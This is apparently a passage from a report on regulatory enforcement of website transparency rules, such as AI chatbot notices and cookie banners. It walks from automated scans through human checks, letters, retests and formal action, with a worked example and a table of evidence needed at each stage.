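Suppose an authority scans 2,000 websites that have a chat window, and the software finds no AI notice on 500. Staff check each of the 500 for five minutes, which takes about 42 hours. They find that the software missed a notice on 60 sites and that 100 of the chatbots only follow fixed menus. On another 40 sites, they can't tell whether the chatbot uses AI.

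That leaves 300 apparent breaches. If six vendors are the providers of 240 of these chatbots, the authority can write to the six vendors and to the operators of the other 60. It can also ask the 40 uncertain operators what their chatbots run on. It would then send 106 letters instead of 500, without accusing any company based on the scan alone.

### From a flag to formal action

The ICO and noyb followed much the same order, from a check of many websites to letters and then to formal action against the organisations that had not complied. Noyb had software do the first check and lawyers confirm the results, while the ICO did its first checks by hand. Each stage needs more evidence than the one before:

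| Stage | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Scan | A dated copy of what the software saw, with the visitor's location and browser settings |
| Human check | A written procedure, and a reviewer who confirms both the fault and that the rule applies |
| Letter | The exact page and test that the organisation failed, what would pass, and a deadline |
| Retest | The same test under the same conditions, on more than one visit |
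| Formal action | Proof of who is responsible, the organisation's reply, and evidence that the breach continued after the letter |

Checking flagged sites by hand takes little time compared with the work that follows. At five minutes each, the 585 sites that failed the ICO's first tests would take about 49 hours to check. If one flag in five were wrong, as with the flags for missing banners in the European crawl by Bouhoula's team, the ICO would send 117 mistaken letters without this check.

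A letter can also correct some errors, because the organisation can point to a disclosure that the audit missed, as some New York employers did when Consumer Reports emailed them. Where an outsider can't tell whether the rule applies, the sender should ask before alleging a breach. A regulator with legal powers can require an answer, while a campaign group or researcher depends on the organisation choosing to reply.

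Deadlines have to match the time a repair takes. The ICO first allowed 30 days, but GRC Solutions, a consultancy, reports that one company in the later campaign had two weeks before its retest. Two weeks may be enough to change a banner's settings or add a sentence to a chat window. An employer that has never commissioned a bias audit would need longer to get one, though it could stop using the unaudited tool at once.

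The retest is also less informative for some AI disclosures than for cookies. An agency that receives a letter about its vague transparency statement may replace it with a longer one that is no more accurate. Before closing such a case, the regulator should ask for a record that supports the new wording, such as the results of the last system test the agency says it ran.
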